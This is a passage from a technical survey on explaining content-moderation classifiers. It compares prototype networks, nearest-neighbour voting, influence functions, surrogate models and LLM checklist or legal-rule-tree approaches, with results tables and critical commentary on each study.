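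The matches are not always so clear. In a negative review, the passage "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" contributed about −0.55 through a prototype that Wei and Zhu interpret as frustration with the film. The same words could easily appear in a positive review.

Wei and Zhu tested ProtoLens on five sets of reviews, on encyclopedia entries and on consumer complaints. The table shows accuracies. ProtoryNet is the more accurate of the two earlier prototype networks they tried, and the word-count model is a logistic regression that ignores word order.

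| Texts | Word counts | MPNet | ProtoryNet | ProtoLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 0.877 | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.903 |
| Amazon products | 0.830 | 0.899 | 0.890 | 0.937 |
| Yelp businesses | 0.908 | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.962 |
| Hotels | 0.905 | 0.961 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| Steam games | 0.844 | 0.913 | 0.876 | 0.931 |
| DBPedia entries | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Consumer complaints | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.927 | 0.945 |

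ProtoLens came first on all seven datasets. Its largest lead over MPNet was 5.7 points on IMDB, but MPNet did worse than word counts there. A well-trained encoder should not, so the baseline was probably weak. On the hotel and encyclopedia datasets, ProtoLens led MPNet by less than half a point.

Keeping prototypes close to real sentences did not reduce ProtoLens's accuracy. When Wei and Zhu removed that step, accuracy on the five review datasets fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points. However, none of the tasks involves content moderation, and at least three of the review datasets have equal numbers of positive and negative texts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well ProtoLens would handle violations that make up 1% of posts. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) extends matching below the sentence level to texts with several labels, which would suit a post that breaks more than one clause of a forum's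 terms.

### Letting labelled texts vote

A platform that already has a trained network can keep its encoder and replace only the last step. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, train a network as usual, extract the embeddings from just before its output layer, and let a simple classifier decide from those. They tried three simple classifiers:

- **k nearest neighbours** finds the k training texts closest to the new one and takes a majority vote of their labels.
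- **A decision tree** asks a series of yes-or-no questions about numbers in the embedding, and takes a majority vote of the training texts that gave the same answers.
- **Clustering** groups the training texts, and gives a new text the majority label of the cluster with the nearest centre.

The resulting explanations are faithful to the simple classifier, not to the original network, and the two can produce different decisions. So the platform has to act on the simple classifier's decisions. If it keeps the network's flags and only displays the neighbours next to them, the explanation is post hoc again.

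Su and colleagues tested the idea on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements written by the language model GPT-3 and labelled by people. These are the percentages for DeBERTa-large, the most accurate of the three main networks they used:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 82.8 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 72.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7 | 75.5 | 68.3 | 71.7 |
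| Decision tree | 82.6 | 76.1 | 62.1 | 68.1 |
| Clustering | 82.2 | 71.1 | 69.4 | 70.2 |

The accuracies are nearly equal, but the decision tree misses about 12 more of every 100 toxic statements than the network. Nearest neighbours misses about six more but raises fewer false alarms. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, nearest neighbours stayed within 0.8 points of the original accuracy for all three networks. The largest loss was 2.8 points, for clustering with BART-large.

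These losses are smaller than in the ProtoTEx experiment, where nearest neighbours scored 0.67 and the ordinary BART-large classifier scored 0.75. This may be because Su and colleagues first trained the encoder on the task, which separates the classes before the vote. The choice of layer may matter too. According to *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026), classifying by the nearest prototype works best a few layers before the end in six Qwen3 language models, and much worse at the final layer in most of them. It would be worth testing several layers before choosing one.

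In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the training texts responsible for a decision are the neighbours that voted on it. A platform that uses five neighbours can show all five. If it uses 100 and shows five, the explanation is easier to read but incomplete, and most of those five might even have the opposite label. This problem is much worse with clustering, where thousands of texts may help set a single cluster's label.

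Su and colleagues also looked for sets of training texts whose removal would change a decision. Suppose three of a post's five nearest neighbours have the label "flag" and two have "allowed". Removing one "flag" neighbour brings in the sixth-nearest text, and if that has the label "allowed", the forum no longer flags the post. The search takes the training texts that support the decision, ranks them by how close they are to the post, removes them in batches until the decision changes, and then tries to shrink the set of removed texts.

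For nearest neighbours, the search found a set of texts whose removal changed the decision in every case, because removing enough supporting texts will always change a vote. The median set had 211 texts on ToxiGen and about 78 on e-SNLI, so an author who thinks that one neighbour has the wrong label usually can't overturn the decision by getting it corrected. The medians for clustering were 6,377 and 140,523. For the decision tree they were only 24 and 89, but the search found a set for just 12% of the ToxiGen statements and 3% of the e-SNLI pairs.

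The encoder was trained on the texts that the search removes, and removing them doesn't change it. The result therefore shows what the vote would have been without those texts, but a platform that had never collected them might have decided differently.

### Prototypes in language models

ProtoTEx and ProtoLens use fairly small encoders and tens of prototypes. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built PRISM, a much larger system that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its largest version has 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes.

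Before each new token, PRISM compares its internal state with every prototype and keeps the most similar ones, at most 32 in the largest version. It adds these up, each multiplied by its similarity aᵢ to the state, and the part of the state that the sum fails to reproduce is the residual r. A matrix W then converts both parts into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

token scores = W r + Σ aᵢ W pᵢ

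Each prototype pᵢ always favours the same tokens. For example, one that responds to phrases like "cultivates in each student a sense of" favours "purpose" and "belonging".

The prototypes reduce accuracy only slightly at this size. Ley and colleagues trained the largest PRISM and an ordinary model on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, and both averaged 48.9% on seven benchmarks. On a second collection, PRISM scored 47.3% and the ordinary model 49.7%, and PRISM caught up only after training on five times as many tokens. The prototypes increase the number of parameters by 1.7% and slow training by about 3%.

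PRISM also provides good evidence that the additional loss terms matter. In a small version trained on children's stories, the average similarity between a prototype and its closest token in the data was 0.18 without the terms that tie prototypes to texts, and 0.99 with them. The prediction loss barely changed, from 1.244 to 1.251. When Ley and colleagues instead added prototypes to a model they had already trained, the similarity reached only 0.47. A developer who wants prototypes that stand for real texts should therefore include these loss terms from the start of training.

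Unlike Koulogeorge and colleagues, Ley and colleagues don't replace prototypes with training examples. They argue that many tokens could follow the same context, so a single example with its one actual next token would represent a prototype badly. In the largest models, prototypes are very similar to their closest tokens, with a similarity of at least 0.94.

The residual is a bigger problem for explanations because it lets information bypass the prototypes. In the small story model, removing the residual raised the prediction loss by 0.64, compared with 8.08 for removing the prototypes. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the prototypes, but listing them does not fully account for a prediction. ProtoTEx has no such bypass, since all the information in its class scores passes through the prototypes.

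Prototypes can also reduce the computation needed to find influential training texts and to edit a model. On a small PRISM model, searching stored records of which prototypes each training text activates was about 470 times faster than a standard method for estimating influence. In the largest model, suppressing 86 prototypes associated with sexual vocabulary lowered the average rating for sexual content from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the rated quality of the text hardly changed.

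It is unclear how much of this would apply to explaining flags. PRISM explains individual tokens, and many of its prototypes represent surface patterns such as dates, web addresses or the second half of a place name. If a moderator prompted such a model with the question of whether a post breaks the rules and it output "yes", the active prototypes might show only that a yes-or-no question is usually followed by "yes" or "no". Ley and colleagues leave explanations of whole passages to future work.

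### Comparisons or rules

Even when a comparison determined the decision, the reader still has to work out what the two texts have in common. ProtoTEx flagged a sentence about a scandal that had "set off a feeding frenzy", and the examples it retrieved included one that called an investigation a "witch hunt" and one about a "Muslim spy ring". Das and colleagues highlight the loaded phrases in their paper, but the model does not produce those highlights. Without them, a reader might conclude that the classifier flags sentences about political scandals.

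The encoder may have responded to the topic. Ley and colleagues warn that prototype explanations are fragile when examples that are close inside the network are not meaningfully similar in the data. ProtoLens leaves less to guess by pointing to a passage, but the reader must still work out which property of the passage matters.

A rule identifies the property that led to a decision. If a forum's rule flags posts that contain a phone number, the author can delete the number and expect the new version to pass. Showing the author an older post that contains a phone number would be a worse explanation, because the author might think the problem was that post's sales pitch. Rules are therefore preferable when people can write down exactly what counts as a violation, as with phone numbers, banned links or known scam phrases. They are also preferable when a platform has to correct an error at once,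 since changing a condition takes minutes and its effects are easy to predict.

Comparison works better when people recognise a violation more easily than they can define it. Contempt, threats and propaganda take too many forms for a list of phrases to cover, and a nearest-neighbour classifier can show the texts that led to a flag even when no rule fires. Nearest neighbours is probably the best first choice for a platform that already has a trained network and reliable labels. Adding or removing a labelled post changes the vote immediately, as with the stored cases in CaseLaw.

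A prototype network is better when someone has to audit the whole classifier, because a person can read the texts around 20 prototypes in an afternoon but not 20,000 labelled posts. ProtoLens is better for long texts. All these designs need training texts the platform is allowed to show, which may exclude private messages. Some authors also won't want to read other people's abuse.

A platform can also combine rules and comparison by classifying each new post by a vote among the five nearest labelled posts, where each violation is labelled with the rule it broke. If four of the five are violations and three of those broke the rule about contempt for women, the platform can name that rule and show the five posts. It would also need plenty of posts labelled "allowed", because a vote among violations alone would flag everything.

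## Explaining an existing classifier through examples

A platform cannot always replace its classifier with one that decides by comparing texts with examples. It may have bought the model from a vendor, or spent months adjusting its moderation to the model's scores. The existing network then keeps making the decisions, and any examples shown beside a flag come from a post hoc procedure. These examples play no part in the decision, unlike the neighbours in Su and colleagues' method, which vote on it.

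Nearest-neighbour search explains a prediction by finding training texts that the network represents similarly to the flagged post. Influence estimation looks for training texts whose removal would have changed the prediction. A surrogate is a simpler, readable model that imitates the classifier, and its explanation describes how the surrogate reached the same label. Nearest-neighbour search and influence estimation require the training texts and access to the inside of the network, whereas a surrogate can work with only the classifier's outputs.

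### Nearest neighbours in the hidden layers

Each hidden layer (any layer between input and output) produces its own embedding of a text, so its nearest neighbours depend on the layer used. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) choose the layer by finding the nearest training example for each of 1,000 test items and counting how often its label matches the network's prediction. For a classifier of animal and vehicle photographs, the match rate rose from 33% at the first layer to 88% at the last.

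Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) also found that the last layer worked best for text. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, they searched for nearest neighbors among embeddings from BERT and a similar encoder, RoBERTa. They rescaled each embedding dimension to have the same average and spread, then measured Euclidean distance. Without rescaling, a few dimensions with a wide range could dominate the distance.

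*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi et al., 2020) compared 14 measures on images, texts and tables. With last-layer embeddings, the most similar training example had the predicted label 89% of the time under cosine similarity and 88% under Euclidean distance, but only 58% under the plain dot product, which favours long embeddings. Joining the embeddings from all layers failed a basic check because, on some datasets, a network with random weights ranked the training examples in much the same order as the trained one. The ranking therefore depended little on what the network had learned.

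The embeddings should come from the classifier itself, not a general-purpose encoder. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studied a BERT classifier that wrongly predicted that one sentence implied another when the two shared many words. The nearest training pairs in the classifier's own embeddings had an average word overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for random pairs. A general-purpose encoder retrieved pairs with an overlap of 0.39, which did not reveal the cause of the error.

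The neighbours also show how well the training data support a prediction. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) retrieves 75 neighbours at every layer and computes "conformity", the share of them with the predicted label. Classifying by these neighbours instead of softmax changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points on five text-classification tasks. A platform could send flags with low conformity to a moderator first, even if the classifier's score is high.

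The neighbours did not necessarily cause the flag. If the training data contain 50 posts much like "I loathe women at work, nothing gets done", removing one of them will hardly change the network. A dissimilar post may matter more, such as a harmless complaint that taught the network what does not count as contempt. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes retrieval by a model's own encoder as reporting similarity, not causation. In *LoRIF* (2026), a study of a 7-billion-parameter language model, similarity search found texts that looked related to a query, but training the model on them for one more step did not necessarily affect its answer.

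Removing neighbours and retraining gives mixed evidence. Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples that their search retrieved most often, and BERT's performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing random examples. The texts that often appear as neighbours therefore matter to the model as a whole, but this doesn't show that the neighbours of one post caused the model to flag it.

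Yadav and Chaudhuri tested whether individual predictions depended on similar training images by removing each test image's nearest neighbours and retraining from scratch. For handwritten digits, at most 1% of predictions changed. For the photographs, 21% changed after they removed one neighbour and 19% after they removed twenty. If the neighbours were responsible, removing more of them should have changed more predictions. Most of the changes probably came from the randomness of retraining, but they did not compare the results with random removals to confirm this.

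### Estimating a text's influence

The direct way to measure a training text's influence is to train the network again without it and see how the prediction changes. With 100,000 training texts, that would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

change in loss on the post ≈ (1/n) × g(post)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(text)

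- The loss is −log of the probability that the classifier gave its predicted label, so it rises when the prediction becomes less likely.
- g(post) is the gradient of that loss. It has one number for each weight in the network, which tells how fast the loss on the post would change if that weight increased. The ᵀ turns the list on its side so that the whole product is a single number.
- g(text) is the same kind of list for the training text, computed with the text's recorded label.
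- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the text's pull on the weights into the distance they would move without it. The weights move less where the loss curves sharply, because the other texts hold them in place.
- n is the number of training texts.

Suppose a network had only one weight and 1,000 training posts. If the gradients are −0.3 for the flagged post and −0.5 for the training post, and the curvature is 0.05, then removing the training post would increase the flagged post's loss by an estimated (1/1000) × (−0.3) × (−0.5) / 0.05 = 0.003. If the flagged post has a "flag" probability of 0.91, its loss is 0.094. Removing the training post would raise the loss to 0.097 and lower the probability to 0.907. The positive sign of the estimate means that the training post supported the flag, though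 only slightly.

Real networks have far too many weights for this calculation. According to Pezeshkpour and colleagues, the Hessian for BERT would take up about 12 petabytes. They approximated its effect for the top five layers, which took about five minutes per test text on a 2015 graphics card, or about six days for a test set of 1,821 texts. Restricting the calculation to the last layer reduced this to under a hundredth of a second per text, while similarity search took under a ten-thousandth of a second.

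The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that neural networks usually violate these assumptions. The usual fixes make the Hessian invertible, but the result then no longer estimates the effect of removing the text. Even the true effect is unstable, because two training runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of one text. Adding up individual effects can also miss the combined effect of a group of similar texts.

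Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that their approximation became less stable as they included more layers. According to *IMU* (2025), an earlier study by Basu and colleagues found that a network's depth, width and regularisation (penalties that limit its weights during training) all affected the accuracy of the estimates.

### Influence against similarity

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether influence functions are better than a similarity search at finding the training texts that matter to a prediction. They used two BERT classifiers, one for the sentiment of film reviews and one for whether one sentence follows from another, and computed the influence functions only for the last layer. For each of 50 test texts, they removed the 50 or 500 training texts that a method ranked highest and retrained the classifier. They then recorded the average change in the probability of the original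 prediction, where a larger drop suggests that the removed texts mattered more.

| Method | Reviews, 50 removed | Reviews, 500 removed | Sentence pairs, 50 removed | Sentence pairs, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Cosine similarity | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Influence functions | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
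| Cosine of gradients | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

With 500 texts removed, every method did far better than random choice. Influence functions did best on the sentence pairs, but no better than chance there when only 50 texts were removed. Neither approach is clearly better, and 50 test texts are too few to settle small differences. Removing 50 well-chosen reviews lowered the probability by less than 0.09, so a handful of examples can explain little, and an author who sees three should not conclude that the flag depended on them.

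Influence functions can be a poor way to choose examples to display. In tests by Hanawa and colleagues, the training text they ranked highest shared the test item's predicted label only 37% of the time. A few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for almost every test item. These tend to be texts the network gets badly wrong, such as mislabelled ones, and they are little help in understanding the post being classified.

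Comparing only the directions of the gradients, with cosine similarity, raised the figure from 37% to 99.6%. Hanawa and colleagues recommend this measure, but it succeeds partly because a gradient depends on the text's label as well as its words, so two texts with the same label tend to have gradients that point in similar directions. Ignoring the gradients' length can also introduce a bias. When Sindlinger and colleagues did so in language models, fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked high as evidence for facts, apparently because a single name counts for more in a very short text.

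Their experiment is the most careful recent test, although it used models that generate text rather than classifiers. They trained one model on a full collection of sentences and another without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern, which confirmed in most cases that the model had learned the pattern from those sentences. Then they checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential contained the pattern. The best results ranged from 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" to 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where simple keyword search reached 100%. Many of the influential sentences without the pattern were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

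Other comparisons conflict. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that similarity search was better at tracing test items to training data of the same class. Nearest neighbours therefore seem the sensible default for a text classifier already in use, as long as the platform presents them as similar texts and not as causes of the prediction.

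Nearest neighbours are also useful for finding labelling errors, a common reason to estimate influence. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of a small training set and looked for nearest neighbours whose labels differed from BERT's predictions. This found 73% of the errors, and 84% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled.

### Training a surrogate to imitate the classifier

In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) explain how a language model classifies texts by training a prototype network, ProtoSurE, to imitate it. The original model still makes the decisions. ProtoSurE needs a sample of texts and the model's predictions for them, but not the correct labels. It splits each text into sentences and turns each sentence into an embedding, giving more weight to words that seemed to affect the original model's prediction. It then scores each sentence the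 way an ordinary prototype network scores a whole text, and adds up the scores.

In the ProtoSurE example, a hotel review praises a spotless room, helpful staff and the breakfast. The sentence about the room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype for cleanliness, whose weight for "positive" is 0.95, so it contributes 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87. The sentence about the staff contributes 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.70 through a service prototype, and the one about breakfast contributes 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. The total for "positive" is 2.02, compared with 0.45 for "negative", so ProtoSurE predicts "positive". The example leaves out the smaller contributions from each sentence's other prototypes.

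These numbers are probably illustrative. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gave the same 0.75 to a sentence that complained of cold pastries but praised the coffee. That sentence shows a risk of the design, which could count a match on the topic of breakfast as praise.

ProtoSurE agreed with the original models on 89.6% of texts on average, across four language models and four datasets. Agreement ranged from 70.2% for a small Llama model on encyclopedia entries to 98.6% for a Qwen model on hotel reviews. Getting close to these figures takes little data. For another Llama model on the hotel reviews, agreement was 96.5% with 128 texts and 98.4% with 1,024.

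In the remaining roughly 10% of cases, ProtoSurE predicts a different label, so its explanation justifies a decision that the original model did not make. The platform can detect these cases by comparing the two predictions, and should withhold the explanation. But these cases are likely to include many borderline texts, whose authors have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

When both models agree, the explanation is harder to judge, because they may have reached the same label for different reasons. If a classifier flags a hateful post only because it mentions women, a surrogate that flags it for its similarity to a prototype of contempt gives a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The difference would show only on other posts where the models disagree. On six standard measures of faithfulness, ProtoSurE did better on average than four methods that score individual words. That result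 is encouraging but does not rule out such cases.

Average agreement, like accuracy, is a poor measure when flags are rare. A platform should measure agreement separately on flagged posts and train the surrogate on a sample that contains many of them.

More prototypes generally improved the faithfulness scores, and Wei and colleagues tried up to 4,000. That is too many for a person to read, so a platform that wants to audit the surrogate may have to use fewer and accept a less faithful surrogate.

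### Choosing a few examples from a long list

Similarity and influence both produce a ranking of the whole training set, from which a reader can look at perhaps three texts. The obvious choice is the top three, but they may be near-copies of one another, or the same outliers that top every list. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a "selection relevance score" for judging a set of examples together. It measures how well a weighted average of the examples' gradients reproduces the gradient of the text in question:

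score = 10 × log₁₀(squared length of the text's gradient / squared length of the error)

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The score is in decibels, and 0 means the examples do no better than a list of zeros. The experiments average the squared lengths over many test texts before dividing.

Suppose the flagged post's gradient is (1, 1), with a squared length of 2. Two examples with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5 and gives a score of about 6. Two copies of (1, 0) leave an error of 1 and score only 3, because the second copy doesn't change the average. Two outliers at (10, 0) leave an error of 82 and score −16.

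Schoenegger and Roth tested selections of ten examples on three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. DataInf approximates influence functions, LESS compares gradients, and BM25 is a standard keyword search. The "balanced" column is for selections that balance rank against variety.

| Ranking | Top ten | Balanced ten | Bottom ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInf | −22.9 | −20.3 | −0.1 |
| LESS | −22.3 | −20.2 | −0.1 |
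| BM25 | 22.2 | 30.0 | −1.0 |

Ten random examples scored −2.6, so the most influential texts did much worse than chance. This result overstates how bad those texts are. Because the weights must add up to 1, the score heavily penalises any example with a large gradient, even one that points in the right direction. The least influential texts probably score near 0 because their gradients are tiny, so their scores don't show that they are good explanations. Schoenegger and Roth do not identify the cause of the low scores. The very high scores for keyword search may mean that the training data contain near-copies of some test items.

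They also checked the score by training the models for one more step on the chosen examples. Training on selections that scored above 0 usually made the original output more likely than training on random examples did. Scores below 0 predicted almost nothing. They treat relevance as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

The balancing method is useful whatever one thinks of the score. It takes the 100 highest-ranked texts and repeatedly adds the one with the largest value of

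(coverage gain + 1)^λ / cost^(1 − λ)

Coverage is the sum of each candidate's similarity to the most similar text already chosen. The penalty is low for highly ranked texts, and λ sets the balance between rank (λ = 0) and coverage (λ = 1).

Suppose a list has three candidates. A and B are near-copies with a similarity of 0.9, and C has a similarity of 0.2 to both. After choosing A, adding B would raise coverage by only 0.1, while adding C would raise it by 0.8. If B costs 4 and C costs 6, then with λ = 0.5 the values are √(1.1/4) = 0.52 for B and √(1.8/6) = 0.55 for C, so the method picks C even though B ranks higher.

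A platform could apply this to the 100 nearest neighbours that have the predicted label, using embeddings instead of gradients. Schoenegger and Roth did not test classifiers or ask people whether the selections helped them, so the platform should check some of the results before relying on them.

### Attaching rules to the examples

A set of neighbours can suggest a rule that describes what the classifier does. Rajani and colleagues looked at a sentence pair that BERT had wrongly labelled a contradiction, and found that its neighbours were mostly contradictions that mentioned colours. This suggested the rule "if the text mentions colours, predict contradiction". A separate method that estimates each word's importance confirmed that BERT was relying on the colour words.

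Wallace and colleagues get closer to a rule automatically. They delete each word in turn and measure how much conformity falls. In film reviews averaging 20 words, this highlighted 3.7 words on average, compared with 5.8 when they measured the fall in the classifier's probability. In a task with sentence pairs, "nobody" was the most important word in every contradiction that contained it. A rule like that exposes a fault in the classifier, so it is useful to developers, but a platform should not give it to an author as the reason for a decision.

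A platform can give authors a reason by running its existing rules on the neighbours. Suppose a flagged post has 20 neighbours labelled "flag", and the rule about women fires on 14 of them. If the rule fires on only 5% of all flagged posts, we would expect one match among 20, so the neighbours clearly share something that the rule captures. If it fires on 65% of all flagged posts, we would expect 13 matches, so 14 tells us nothing specific about these neighbours. The platform should also check nearby posts labelled "allowed". If the rule fires on those just as often, it does not explain why the classifier treats the two groups differently.

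This involves more guesswork than using training data that record which rule each post broke. Training a classifier only on "flag" and "allowed" does little to make it distinguish contempt for women from contempt for immigrants, so a post expressing one may have neighbours expressing the other.

Hanawa and colleagues measured a similar loss. They randomly merged each dataset's classes into two larger ones, trained models on those, and checked whether the most similar example came from the same original class. It did 64% of the time with last-layer cosine similarity and 75% of the time with the cosine of gradients. By that measure, 25% to 36% of the examples would illustrate the wrong rule. The loss could be greater for hate speech, where the categories resemble each other more than randomly merged ones do.

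Moderators can recover some of this information by recording which rule each of a few hundred flagged posts broke. With 300 such posts, the platform can count how often a post and its nearest neighbour in the set broke the same rule. A result of 64% would have a margin of error of about 5 points. If the rate is too low, the platform can search only the posts that broke the rule a moderator has chosen.

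## Having a language model apply written rules

A language model can apply a rule written as an ordinary sentence, such as "the post expresses contempt for people because of their sex". Unlike a keyword rule, the model could flag "Females wreck every team they join" without flagging "I hate how often women get interrupted in meetings". The rule's wording could come almost directly from the forum's terms. In the YouTube experiment by Wang and colleagues, a language model given written instructions caught far more unwanted comments than keyword rules did, at about the same precision.

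A platform can split its rule into narrow yes-or-no questions, have the model answer each one, and use a fixed procedure to turn the answers into a label. For example, a forum might ask whether a post is about people of a particular sex, whether it expresses contempt for them, and whether the author endorses that contempt instead of quoting it. The forum flags the post only if all three answers are "yes", so anyone can see that a flagged post would not have been flagged if the third answer had been "no". The answers don't show how the neural network reached them, but a person can check each one against the post.

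Alternatively, the platform can give the model the whole policy and ask it for a decision and the rule that the post breaks. This takes one request instead of several, but the model may name a rule that was not the reason for its decision, so the platform has to test for this separately.

### Ten questions and a learned tree

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, replace the question "is this hate speech?" with a checklist, which they derived from the definitions of five organisations and five social media platforms. The questions ask whether:

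1. the text targets people for a protected characteristic, such as religion or sex
2. it is derogatory or hostile towards them
3. it contains a slur
4. it dehumanises or vilifies them
5. it blames them for society's problems
6. it calls for discrimination or exclusion
7. it threatens or wishes harm
8. it incites or endorses violence
9. the writer means it, and is not quoting or joking
10. a reasonable member of the group would feel attacked.

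Each question has its own prompt, with a short explanation and a few examples. The model writes a brief justification and then "yes" or "no", without seeing the other questions. The prompts never ask for the final label, but each one opens by calling the model an expert in hate speech detection, which makes the purpose fairly clear. If the model refuses to answer, a program chooses "yes" or "no" by which has the higher probability as the next word.

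Ten yes-or-no answers can combine in 1,024 ways. A decision tree, trained on labelled texts, checks the answers one at a time to reach a prediction. Girón and colleagues trained the tree on each dataset because the definition of hate speech varies between datasets.

The table compares three classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The first is the checklist, answered by a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The second is the same model fine-tuned as an ordinary classifier, and the third is a fine-tuned BERT.

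| Training texts | Test texts | Checklist | Fine-tuned Mistral | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | same dataset | 0.842 | 0.912 | 0.869 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | four others | 0.897 | 0.910 | 0.742 |
| HateXplain | same dataset | 0.830 | 0.924 | 0.866 |
| HateXplain | four others | 0.901 | 0.658 | 0.688 |
| Stormfront | same dataset | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.845 |
| Stormfront | four others | 0.863 | 0.809 | 0.665 |

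The checklist does a little worse than BERT on familiar texts in two of three cases and much better on unfamiliar ones, although some of that advantage must come from the far larger model. The case for the checklist over fine-tuning the same model is weaker. The score of 0.658 looks like the result of a failed training run, since the other seven language models scored between 0.788 and 0.884 in that test. Across all eight models and three training sets, fine-tuning did better than the checklist on unfamiliar datasets in 16 of 24 comparisons.

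Girón and colleagues still call the checklist more robust, because they divide each score on another dataset by the score on the training dataset. This ratio favors classifiers that score poorly on the training dataset. With the smallest model, the checklist scored 0.642 on the training dataset and an average of 0.684 elsewhere, for a ratio of 107%. The fine-tuned version had a ratio of only 95%, but its scores were higher in both cases, at 0.894 and 0.851.

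The checklist clearly beats asking the model directly whether a text is hate speech. For the Mistral model, AUC was 0.08 to 0.18 higher on all five datasets. The checklist method also used worked examples and labelled texts from other datasets, so the split into questions may not explain all of the improvement.

Errors can come from the model's answers or from the tree. In one published example, the model answered that a text saying "women ain't shit" contains a slur, that the writer means it and that it dehumanises women. The tree flagged the text, in agreement with the annotators. But "ain't shit" is not a slur, so an author who received this trace would get a false reason for a correct flag. In another example, the model counted "lunatics" as a slur, and the tree flagged a text that annotators had labelled as not hateful.

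The tree mostly uses the questions about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement. It rarely uses the question of whether the text targets a protected group, probably because a "yes" to the other questions usually implies that it does. This does little harm to accuracy but can produce odd reasons. For example, one text insults a single person and includes a sexual threat. The tree classifies it as not hate speech because it contains a threat that the writer means but does not scapegoat or dehumanise a group. The better reason is that the text attacks an individual and not a protected group, but the question about protected groups is not on the path that the tree follows for this text.

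Speed is a practical problem. On one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, the Mistral model took 1.24 seconds to answer all ten questions about a text. A platform with a million posts a day would need about 14 such cards running constantly.

### A statute as a logic tree

A platform can avoid odd paths by having a person write the procedure that combines the answers. Rulemapping works this way. German courts, law firms and agencies have used the method for more than two decades, originally without neural networks. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) combines it with language models to apply section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which punishes incitement to hatred. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, and the experiments used a proprietary commercial version of the method.

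Slightly simplified, the tree for the first part of the provision is:

punishable = attack AND protected target AND suited to disturbing the public peace

An attack is either incitement to hatred or a call for violent or arbitrary measures. A protected target is a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or an individual attacked for belonging to one of these. A language model answers each of these smallest questions with "yes" or "no", given a short summary of the legal commentary and court decisions relevant to that question. The answers are then combined using ordinary logic.

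One post in the test data calls ethnic Germans "potatoes" and a subhuman race that deserves to be wiped out. It calls for violence, and Germans count as a protected target. But in von Cossel's analysis, the post is not suited to disturbing the public peace, because the majority population does not face a realistic threat of exclusion. That one negative answer is enough to make the post not punishable under this provision, so a lawyer who disagrees knows which answer to dispute.

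The dataset has 1,000 German social media posts, each labelled by two paid laypeople. The main test uses the 868 posts on which they agreed. For comparison, the same language models received a long prompt containing the statute, the definitions, the logic in words, and instructions to work through the elements one by one.

| Language model | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Long prompt: precision | Long prompt: recall |
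|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Judging from these scores, about 80 of the 868 posts were punishable. With the tree, GPT-4o caught about 67 of them and raised about 14 false alarms. With the long prompt, it caught nearly all 80 but raised about 150 false alarms. A minimal prompt without definitions did about as badly as the long one. Many of the models' false alarms came from treating anything offensive as illegal. For instance, most of the prompted models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which is an offence under a different subsection.

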